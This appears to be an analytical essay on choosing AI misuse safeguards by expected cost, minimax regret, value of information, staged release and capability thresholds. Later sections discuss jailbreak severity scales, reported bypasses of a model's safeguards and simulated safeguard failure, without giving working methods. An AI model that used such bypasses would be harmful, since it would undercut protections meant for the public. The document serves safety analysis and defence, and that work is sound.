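The developer chooses the safeguard whose largest regret is smallest. The 50-day safeguard has regrets of 4.8, 0 and 46 against the three attackers, and the 500-day safeguard has regrets of 58.8, 54 and 0. The largest regrets are 46 and 58.8, so the developer chooses the 50-day safeguard.

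Anderson and Zachary trace minimax regret to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). The rule fixes two faults of the worst-case rule. Harm that no safeguard affects cancels out, because it is in both totals. An unstoppable attacker has little effect on the comparison, because each safeguard's regret against him is just its cost. If the table had a fourth attacker with 5,000 days, the choice under minimax regret would still be 50 days.

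Anderson and Zachary tested the worst-case rule and minimax regret on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, compared with 0.325 from minimising expected cost. Minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities, but the probabilities carried little information because the two scenarios were equally likely.

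Minimax regret appeals to public bodies partly because a fixed procedure protects them from accusations of favouritism. Britain's National Grid has used it to decide each year which network improvements to start. But the procedure is only as neutral as the list of scenarios. Suppose the strongest attacker in the table has 440 days instead of 500. Stopping him costs $52.8 million, so the largest regret of the 50-day safeguard rises to $53.2 million, while that of a 440-day safeguard is $51.6 million. A 12% change in the estimate for one attacker therefore leads the developer to build the 440-day safeguard instead of the 50-day one, even though the 50-day safeguard still has a much lower expected cost.

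Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this. If a planner chooses n quantities and the costs behave smoothly enough, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice, however many the planner lists. They conclude that planners who use these rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

### Why regret depends on the list of options

A safeguard's regret can also change when the developer adds or removes other options. Suppose a vendor offers a $40 million screening service that stops only the 500-day attacker and can't be combined with the other safeguards. Its totals are 140, 140 and 40, so its largest regret is 138.8 and the developer wouldn't buy it. But it lowers the lowest total against the 500-day attacker from 60 to 40, which raises the 50-day safeguard's largest regret from 46 to 66. The 500-day safeguard's largest regret stays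 at 58.8, so the developer switches to it, even though neither safeguard has changed.

Economists say such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option nobody chooses shouldn't affect the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which a player is indifferent between three actions, but prefers one of the remaining two after losing the third. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can turn any option that is the cheapest in some scenario into the minimax-regret choice, and they warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. An employee who wants a weak or a strong safeguard could do the same by proposing a decoy.

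A decoy can change the choice only if it does better than every existing option against some attacker, as the screening service does, so the developer can ask whether that option is real. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a related condition in setting out the principles that a consistent version of the rule obeys. Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes an extreme decoy less effective. But they prove that, when there are at least three options, any rule based on ordinary regrets that is never affected by irrelevant options must be equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

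Comparing safeguards in pairs by their largest regret can produce a cycle. Suppose safeguard X has total losses of 3, 1 and 0 against three attackers, Y has 0, 3 and 1, and Z has 1, 0 and 3. Between X and Y, the largest regrets are 3 and 2, so Y wins. Likewise, Z beats Y and X beats Z. A committee that compared two safeguards and then compared the winner with the third would always choose the one it considered last.

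Like limit lines for accidents, the worst-case rule can give different answers depending on how a developer divides up its decisions. Suppose a biology safeguard and a cybersecurity safeguard each cost $3 million in a quiet year. In an active year each pays for itself, and going without it costs $4 million. Two teams deciding separately will each buy their safeguard, since the worst case is $3 million with it and $4 million without it. A single team deciding on both will buy only one, since the worst case is $8 million with neither, $4 million with one and $6 million with both. Minimizing expected cost means buying both if the probability of an active year is above 3/7, whether the decisions are made separately or together.

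### Encryption against an attacker with an unknown budget

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret to a security problem outside AI. An organisation decides what share of its systems each of eight cryptographic algorithms should protect. The attacker sees which algorithm protects his target and picks the methods that gain him the most within his budget. The organisation earns points for data that stays safe and loses points for computing power, memory and delay. It must also avoid relying too much on any one family of algorithms.

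Choosing randomly among the options can reduce regret. In the three-attacker table, a developer that chose 10 days with probability 5%, 50 days with 54% and 500 days with 41% would reduce its largest average regret from 46 to about 27. This helps only if attackers can't seek out the weakly protected systems.

Kouam and colleagues worked out the organisation's best plan for attacker budgets of 11, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units, then tested each plan against the other budgets. The best possible score falls from 70 points against the smallest budget to 19 against the two largest.

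| Plan | Largest regret (points) | Budget at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Best for 11 | 4.2 | 25 and 30 |
| Best for 15 | 16.1 | 11 |
| Best for 20 | 16.2 | 11 |
| Best for 25 or 30 | 26.3 | 11 |
| Minimax-regret mix | 3.3 | 11, 15, 25 and 30 |

The plan for the largest budget also has the best worst case, because a richer attacker never leaves the organisation better off in these figures. Its regret is large because it makes little use of algorithms that perform well against a poor attacker. The minimax-regret mix has much lower regret, but only 0.9 points lower than the plan for the smallest budget.

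The ranking of the single-budget plans depends on which budgets are on the list. If the budget of 11 is removed, the largest regret of the plan for 20 falls from 16.2 to 2.2, and that plan becomes the best of them.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. Kouam and colleagues took computing speeds from published benchmarks, but they inferred the value of the protected data and the operating costs, and chose the weights that convert everything into points. They approximated many of the attacks' chances of success from descriptions in other papers. They measure the work an attack takes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations, and add these logarithms when an attacker combines methods. Two attacks of 12 units need 4,096 operations each, so together they need 8,192, or 13 units. The model gives 24 units, or nearly 17 million operations, so it greatly overstates the work needed for combined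 attacks. The largest share of the recommended mix, 40%, goes to a hash function, which can't encrypt a message that somebody later needs to read. The results illustrate how the method works but are poor evidence about which algorithms to use.

### Averaging over several distributions

A developer that doesn't trust any one distribution can use several. It gives each a weight, calculates every safeguard's expected cost under each distribution, and chooses the safeguard with the lowest weighted average cost. The earlier calculation with three possible medians for attackers' resources worked this way.

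Suppose one forecaster gives the three attackers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The 50-day safeguard has an expected cost of $16 million under the first forecast and $66 million under the second, while the 500-day safeguard costs $60 million under both. If the forecasts are weighted equally, the 50-day safeguard's expected cost is $41 million, so it is the better choice.

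The weights are themselves probabilities, and a developer has even less evidence for them than for the original ones. This is the usual objection to using weights, but the choice may not depend on them much. In this example, the developer should stay with 50 days unless it gives the second forecaster more than 88% of the weight.

Another method uses no weights and judges each safeguard by its highest expected cost under any candidate distribution. The comparison is then 66 against 60, so the developer builds 500 days of strength, a choice that depends only on the gloomier forecast. *Choice Structures in Games* explains that this rule avoids the trouble with irrelevant options. However, the rule can be very cautious, and it becomes the worst-case rule if the developer allows every possible distribution. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a compromise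 that gives each distribution a weight and applies the regret rule to the weighted results, so that an implausible forecast counts for less.

A developer can also restrict the distributions it considers using only judgements it trusts. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners build their analysis around core scenarios and require each extreme scenario to be less likely than its core scenario. Suppose the developer is sure only that the 500-day attacker is no more likely than the 50-day one. The probability of the 500-day attacker then can't exceed one half, so the 50-day safeguard has an expected cost of at most 6 + 50 = $56 million. The 500-day safeguard costs $60 million, so the developer can choose the 50-day one without estimating any attacker's probability.

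There is also an argument that every choice involves probabilities, at least implicitly. Savage later proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking conditions acts as if they had probabilities and were minimising an expected loss. A developer that builds 500 days of strength in the table acts as if it thinks the strongest attacker is more likely than not to come. But the worst-case rule and minimax regret can choose a safeguard that no probabilities could justify. Suppose one safeguard has a total of 4 whichever of two attackers comes, another has totals of 0 and 5, and a third has 5 and 0. Both rules choose the first, but whatever the probabilities, one of the other two has an expected total of 2.5 or less.

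Savage's conditions are open to dispute. A developer that cares more about avoiding disaster than about consistency might reasonably reject one of them, but it should know which one it is rejecting.

### How convex harm moves the switching point

If the strongest attacker has probability q, the 50-day safeguard has an expected cost of 6 + 100q and the 500-day safeguard costs 60. A developer that minimises expected cost therefore chooses 500 days only when it thinks q is above 0.54. Its estimate is 0.1, and the 50-day safeguard would still have the lower expected cost if the true probability were five times that.

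Now suppose harm grows in proportion to resources between 50 and 500 days, so that the 500-day attacker does $1,000 million of harm. The 500-day safeguard becomes the better choice when q exceeds 0.054, the value at which 6 + 1,000q = 60. At the developer's estimate of 0.1, the 50-day safeguard has an expected cost of $106 million, against $60 million for the 500-day safeguard. If harm grew with the square of resources, the 500-day attacker would do $10 billion of harm and the threshold would fall to 0.0054. When expected harm is infinite, as it was for some heavy tails, any probability above zero is enough to justify switching.

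Minimax regret has the same problem. The regret of the 50-day safeguard against the strongest attacker grows with the harm he does, and it exceeds 58.8 once that harm passes $113 million. Above that level of harm, minimax regret picks 500 days, as the worst-case rule does, even if the strongest attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. With convex harm, both rules let the developer avoid estimating a small probability only because they ignore how small it is.

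Estimating that probability takes far more evidence as harm becomes more convex. Suppose the developer could identify past attackers at random and found none of the strongest kind. With four attackers, it could be 95% confident that the strongest kind makes up less than 54% of all attackers. With 54, the limit would fall to 5.4%, and with 554, to 0.54%.

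## Testing first and adjusting later

A developer that doubts its probability estimates can run tests to try to improve them before choosing a safeguard, or it can choose now and correct the choice when it learns more. Tests cost money and may delay the release, while a correction may come too late.

### What knowing the attacker is worth

The value of information is how much expected loss falls if the developer learns an uncertain quantity before choosing safeguards. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal reduces expected loss when used optimally, so a developer that misreads its evidence gains less.

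In the three-attacker example, where attackers with 10, 50 and 500 days have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best choice was a 50-day safeguard with an expected cost of $16 million. If the developer knew which attacker was coming, it would build just enough to stop him, at a cost of $1.2 million, $6 million or $60 million. Its expected cost would be

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = $8.5 million,

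so the knowledge is worth up to $7.5 million a year. About $4.6 million of that comes from stopping the strongest attacker, and the rest from not overbuilding against the weakest.

If the strongest attacker would do $1,000 million of harm instead of $100 million, the best choice without information is 500 days at $60 million. With perfect information the expected cost is still $8.5 million, so the information is worth $51.5 million, nearly seven times as much as before. Even without information, the developer would stop the strongest attacker, so the whole gain comes from building less in the nine years out of ten when he doesn't come. Raising his harm to $10 billion wouldn't make the information more valuable, because the developer would make the same choices.

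Information has no value if it can't change the developer's choice. If the strongest attacker had either 1,000 or 5,000 days, stopping him would cost $120 million or $600 million, respectively. Both amounts are more than the $100 million of harm he would do in the original example, so the developer has no reason to pay to find out how many days he has.

### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the strongest attacker is coming, and an investigation of suspicious accounts raises an alarm 80% of the time when he is and 10% of the time when he isn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After an alarm, the probability that the strongest attacker is coming is 0.08/0.17, or 47%. Without an alarm, it is 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%.

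| Harm from strongest attacker | Best choice without the test | After an alarm | After no alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 days | 50 days | 50 days | 0 |
| $1 billion | 500 days | 500 days | 50 days | $24.8 million |
| $10 billion | 500 days | 500 days | 500 days | 0 |

In the first row, the developer should switch to 500 days only if the probability of the strongest attacker exceeds 54%, and an alarm doesn't raise it that far. In the last row, the threshold is 0.54%, and the absence of an alarm doesn't lower the probability below it. For the absence of an alarm to justify a weaker safeguard, the test would have to miss fewer than about 4% of the strongest attackers, and this limit gets stricter as the potential harm grows.

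Real tests before a release have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before launch without finding a broadly effective way past them. If the total was 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour days, the earlier method for tests without a success rules out only rates above about one success per 200 days of work. An attacker with 180 days could still have up to a 58% chance of success. The testing also did not prevent the government from acting, three days after the launch, on the Amazon researchers' report of a narrower method, which Anthropic considers minor.

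### Choosing twice

In a two-stage choice, the developer sets a safeguard now and changes it when evidence arrives. Suppose the developer can notice when an attacker gets past the safeguard and can strengthen it before the attacker does any harm. The developer pays the full year's price for the extra days, and the strongest attacker would do $1 billion of harm.

How often the correction comes in time depends on how long attackers take to do harm after getting past the safeguard. If that time averages m days and follows an exponential distribution, a response that takes D days comes in time with probability e^(−D/m). The last three columns show the expected cost, in millions of dollars, of starting with each safeguard strength.

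| Average time until harm | Response time | Attackers stopped in time | Start with 10 days | Start with 50 days | Start with 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7 days | 93% | 17.7 | 18.5 | 60 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 72% | 43.3 | 38.2 | 60 |
| 5 days | 7 days | 25% | 100.9 | 82.7 | 60 |
| 5 days | 30 days | 0.2% | 130.9 | 105.8 | 60 |

Against slow attacks, a developer that responds within a month should start with 50 days instead of 500, and one that responds within a week can start with 10. Against attacks that take about five days, even a one-week response is too slow, so the developer should start with all 500 days.

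The correction also has to be cheap. If emergency protection costs ten times as much as planned protection, starting with 50 days in the second row costs $73 million, and the developer should again start with 500. Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is an expensive correction. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company argued that if every isolated bypass led to a withdrawal, companies could hardly release advanced models. The classifier that Anthropic trained during the suspension is a cheaper correction. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

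The table assumes that the developer notices every attacker who gets past the safeguards, which is optimistic because developers find it hard to tell attackers from customers. If the developer notices only half of these attackers, every percentage in the third column halves.

A developer can also start strict and loosen later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Suppose the developer learns three months into the year which attacker it faces, and can do nothing about an attack that comes earlier. If the strongest attacker would do $1 billion of harm, the year costs $21.4 million on average if the developer starts with 500 days and $32.9 million if it starts with 50. If that attacker would do only $100 million of harm, starting with 500 days still costs $21.4 million, but starting with 50 costs $10.4 million. Starting strict suits threats whose worst outcomes are very costly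 and arrive too quickly to correct.

### How long the developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues turn the second stage into three policies. First, the developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold T. Second, the testers keep working after release, for months at a time, because new ways past the safeguards will emerge and more people will look for them, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Third, if the uplift model, which converts the testers' evasion times into expected harm, predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's cautious estimate of the time it needs.

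To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a total failure of the safeguards. Attackers begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day somebody finds a way past them that works for every request, leaving the model effectively unprotected from then on. In their illustrative run, the risk passed T three months after the failure, so a developer that needs one month to fix the problem would have about two months to notice it.

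The delay exists because attackers still have to do the work after a safeguard fails. In the earlier invented example, the safeguard doubled the time an attack took, and an attacker who spent 80 days had a 5% chance of success. If the safeguard fails on his 40th day, he has done 20 days' worth of work and can do 40 more in the remaining 40, so his chance is between 5% and 12%. An attacker who starts after the failure needs 80 days to reach 12%.

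The three-month figure depends on the numbers Clymer and colleagues used, and a developer whose risk is already close to T would have less time. It also depends on the assumption that the failure doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. News that a powerful model had lost its protection would probably attract more attackers, and if twice as many people tried, the risk would double.

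This policy works only if the developer can notice and correct a failed safeguard before an attacker can use the failure to do harm. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month is too slow a response if a way past the safeguards lets a user do great harm in a few days, and they leave such threats as an open question. For these threats, a developer has to rely on the safeguards it built at the start or not release the dangerous capability.

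Anthropic's response plan calls for faster action on more severe bypasses. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But its example of that class is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a response that begins then can limit the damage but can't prevent it.

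### What a developer cannot take back

A developer can tighten a model's safeguards or withdraw the model while it runs only on the developer's own computers, but not after publishing the weights. Real options theory, which values the ability to decide later, deals with such irreversible decisions. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to firms adopting AI, a firm should generally require more than a positive expected value before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns.

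Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $100 million of benefits but carries a 10% chance of $500 million of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 100 − 50 = $50 million. The developer could instead offer the model only through its own service for a year, which would lose $20 million of the benefits but reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the developer then published only a safe model, the expected value would be 0.9 × 80 = $72 million. The option to wait is therefore worth $22 million, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value.

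The value of testing first depends on how much the developer learns. If the year reveals the danger less than about 48% of the time, publishing immediately is better. The developer must also be willing to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from the management literature that a sequence of steps isn't a real option unless it includes a meaningful later decision. If a developer would widen access on schedule regardless of what it learned, staging the release would only delay it.

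Staged access gives a developer the option to test first and adjust later. In September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to give other approved customers access over the next few weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company had also sent 304 critical findings about Linux, with proposed fixes, to its maintainers.

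Giving defenders a model first protects people only if they finish their repairs before attackers get something comparable. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts a probability on this. If defenders finish at rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

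With μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a one-year period, defenders have a 70% chance of finishing before attackers within the period. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance is 11%, and extending early access indefinitely would barely raise it.

Withholding a model can give attackers an advantage. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so restricting the model delays defenders longer. That alone doesn't justify publishing the weights, because publication also helps less capable attackers, who would otherwise have no substitute. Commey also adds a one-time penalty for publication, because nobody can recall the copies, and makes harm a convex function of the attackers' lead over the defenders.

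At the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders early access for about 1.7 years, then publish with safeguards. But the values are illustrative, and the ranking changes with them. Permanent restriction was best in 18% of 2,048 input combinations, and in 32% when Commey widened the input ranges. Permanent restriction did best when misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

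*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to analyse Anthropic's decision to release Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. It also finds early access better than an immediate public release across the range of costs it examines. As in Commey's model, early access helps because defenders can start repairs while attackers still have an older AI model.

### Whether to wait for evidence

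Waiting hurts people who would have used the model well, which is partly why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked instead of holding it back. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" in launching models. In the example above, a test worth $24.8 million isn't worth waiting for if the delay costs users $30 million. The developer could avoid most of that cost by releasing the model with a 500-day safeguard while the test runs, provided the safeguard doesn't block most of what users want.

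There may also be little to learn by waiting. If one attacker comes each year and a tenth of attackers are of the strongest kind, there is a 59% chance that none of the strongest appears in five years. If only one in a thousand is of that kind, the chance is 99.5%. The first evidence of such an attacker may be the catastrophe itself.

Even a few such sightings may not change the choice. Suppose the developer trusts the two forecasters from the previous section equally, one of whom gave the strongest attacker a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.6, and every successful attack does $100 million of harm. Seeing one attacker of the strongest kind raises the developer's trust in the forecaster who gave 0.6 to 86%, just short of the 88% at which it should switch from 50 days to 500. Seeing two in a row would make it switch, but the chance of getting that evidence is worth only about $0.9 million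 a year, and collecting it would take two years.

The case for waiting is stronger when the developer is unsure what its model can do. The developer can test the model before release, and if a trial or benchmark finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason to strengthen the safeguard before anyone uses that ability. Even then, according to Commey's calculation, the delay must hold back attackers more than the people trying to stop them.

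## How developers and governments make the choice now

Developers' published policies name abilities that a model must not have without extra protection. They rarely weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

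### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons. The developer tests each model and adds a set of safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. For cyberattacks, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds the condition that the model could enable serious harm without those safeguards. Developers start from threat models that describe the tools, skills and resources of attackers ranging from novices to advanced groups. But once they have set the threshold, the choice of safeguards depends only on the model's capability.

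A threshold is therefore a decision rule that doesn't average over attackers, although whoever sets it has to assume something about them. To see why in the stopping model, suppose that a more capable AI model lets a successful attacker do more harm, and that the developer can choose between a standard package of safeguards with a strength of 26 days and a strict one with a strength of 135 days. As before, the median attacker has 10 days and each day of strength costs $0.1 million a year.

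| Harm per successful attack ($m) | Expected cost, standard ($m) | Expected cost, strict ($m) | Best strength and its expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 13.5 | 26 days, $4.3m |
| 66 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 57 days, $8.4m |
| 100 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 66 days, $9.6m |
| 1,000 | 172 | 18.1 | 135 days, $18.1m |

The developer should switch to the strict package when a successful attack would do about $66 million of harm. The rule does worst at that point, where it costs $5.4 million a year more than the ideal safeguard. A well-placed threshold is therefore a decent approximation for models that would do between $10 million and $1 billion of harm per attack.

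But the right threshold depends on the attackers. If the median attacker had 40 days instead of 10, the developer should switch to the strict package at about $20 million. If it kept the threshold at $66 million and released a model that would do $60 million of harm per attack, it would choose the standard package even if it had measured that harm perfectly. Its expected cost would be $42.6 million a year, compared with $20.2 million with the strict package.

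*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related criticism of the tests themselves. Risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen and estimating its consequences. Choosing a dangerous ability to test identifies the hazard, and the test result helps estimate its frequency, but the result doesn't show how many people would try the attack or how much damage they would do.

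Developers also disagree about what baseline to use when measuring how much a model helps attackers. If a competitor's model already gives similar help, a new model adds little compared with today's tools but may add a lot compared with a world without AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. It also says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion, which is reasonable because most of the people at risk are not customers.

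Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report that grades the main developers, recommends replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It asks OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable, let outsiders enforce them and notify authorities when a model crosses one. Quantitative thresholds would be easier to check, but even a precise test score measures only capability. To tie the score to risk, the developer would need to estimate who would use the capability and what they could do with it.

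### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, they apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. Its announcement called the step precautionary and provisional, because the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had done for every earlier model.

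OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm.

According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the one above High, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. Only a small group of testers got access to its full cyber abilities.

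Precaution of this kind can be consistent with minimising expected cost. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, C the yearly cost of the extra safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent in a year if it does. The safeguards are worth switching on if

p × H > C,

that is, if H/C is greater than 1/p.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Harm prevented must exceed the cost by a factor of |
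|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

Suppose an unprotected model with the ability would create a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. At $8 million per life, the expected harm is $800 million a year. If the safeguards would prevent all of it and cost $40 million, the ratio of harm prevented to cost is 20, and the developer should act once p exceeds 5%. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A harm function that gave extra weight to large attacks would lower it further.

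The words "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 40% or of 0.5%, so they don't settle whether the safeguards are worthwhile. A developer that always acts on them is close to following the worst-case rule, and it will act very often because dangerous abilities are hard to rule out. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out that language models nearly triple the completion rate.

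Over-classifying a model wastes the money spent on its safeguards. If p is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, the developer wastes $40 million in nine cases out of ten. It should still pay for the safeguards, because protecting ten such models would cost $400 million, and the one dangerous model expected among them would otherwise do $800 million of harm. At a p of 2%, the safeguards cost two and a half times the harm they prevent on average.

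Some of this burden falls on people who defend against attacks. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It blocks clearly malicious work such as ransomware. It also blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with the owner's permission, until it can better identify legitimate testers. To leave a safety margin, it blocks a large fraction of a third, lower-risk group, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some of the fourth, which includes fixing bugs and analysing logs. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, gives a small example. The writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on ways past AI safeguards when its classifier switched him to an older model.

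Anthropic explains these groups by comparing how much an ability helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which is an informal version of the expected-cost calculation. Suppose one in 1,000 requests of some type comes from an attacker who would do $50,000 of harm with the answer, and blocking a legitimate request costs its user $20. Answering a request then does $50 of expected harm, so the developer should block the whole type. If other models would give the attacker nine-tenths of the benefit, answering adds only $5 of expected harm, and the developer should answer. By similar reasoning, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but accepts that it may find the rest.

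### Rating the ways past a safeguard

When someone finds a way past a released model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with version 1.0 of its own scale, which is open for comment until 21 December. The Forum's scale has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes how similar the two scales are, and that Anthropic helped found the Forum.

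| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers gain nothing beyond existing tools | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
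| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds them to give a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can be. Anthropic adds four scores nearly identical to these to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but never lower it.

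Both scales measure capability gain against the tools attackers have at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have given attackers a new capability. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

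Anthropic intends its levels to be "exponential rather than linear", with each several times more serious than the one below, but it doesn't specify a factor. It makes this claim only about the final levels, not about a point on each component. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari's *Explained*, an article about the Forum's framework, mentions any multiple of harm for the Forum's steps.

The multiple matters because expected harm is roughly the number of people who obtain the jailbreak, times the share who can use it, times the number of things they can attack, times the extra harm of each attack. Adding scores can rank jailbreaks correctly if every point multiplies expected harm by the same factor, because the scores then act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If a point multiplies harm by more on one component than on another, the ranking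 can be wrong.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 7 |
| Relative harm if every point multiplies it by 3 | 729 | 2,187 |
| Relative harm if capability gain multiplies it by 10 and the rest by 3 | 27,000 | 7,290 |

If each point on every scale multiplies harm by 3, ranking by the sum correctly puts B first. If each point of capability gain instead multiplies harm by 10, A is nearly four times as harmful as B but still has the lower sum. Anthropic's reviewers could correct this by ranking A higher, and the Forum's floor might have the same effect.

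A ceiling can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose jailbreak D scores 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, meaning it gives a small advantage to a huge number of petty criminals. With the same factors of 10 and 3, its relative harm is 196,830, seven times that of A. If D's low capability gain keeps its rating below A's, the developer will fix A first, even though D is more harmful.

The ceiling is right, however, when capability gain is zero. A well-known trick that does nothing new would score 0 for capability gain but might score 3 on each of the other three factors, for a total of 9 out of 12, although it adds no harm. Anthropic avoids this by ending the assessment if capability gain is zero.

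The problem with the plug-in choice also arises when scores are uncertain. Suppose reviewers think a jailbreak's capability gain is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and compromise on 2. If each point multiplies harm by 10, the two possibilities have relative harms of 10 and 1,000, which average 505, while a score of 2 means 100. An average of 505 corresponds to a score of about 2.7, or 3 on a scale of whole numbers. So if the steps are exponential, reviewers who are unsure between two scores should lean towards the higher one.

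According to Kumari, the Forum's ratings should help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but the most harmful one isn't always the best to start with. Suppose one jailbreak does $200,000 of harm a day and takes 40 days to fix, and another does $50,000 a day and takes 2 days. If the same team has to fix both in turn, starting with the more harmful one leads to $8 million + $2.1 million = $10.1 million of harm, while starting with the quicker one leads to $0.1 million + $8.4 million = $8.5 million.

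Both jailbreak scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, because the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach it. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. A system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw reportedly achieved the same protection with an eighth of the work.

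The jailbreak scales do better on this point, since two of their four components concern likelihood. But neither scale counts the attackers, and a jailbreak's ease of use doesn't show how many people want to use it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also objects that the same jailbreak does far more damage on a model that controls a company's systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Its writer is a founding member of a rival scoring project and would like that project to house the standard, but that doesn't make his criticisms wrong.

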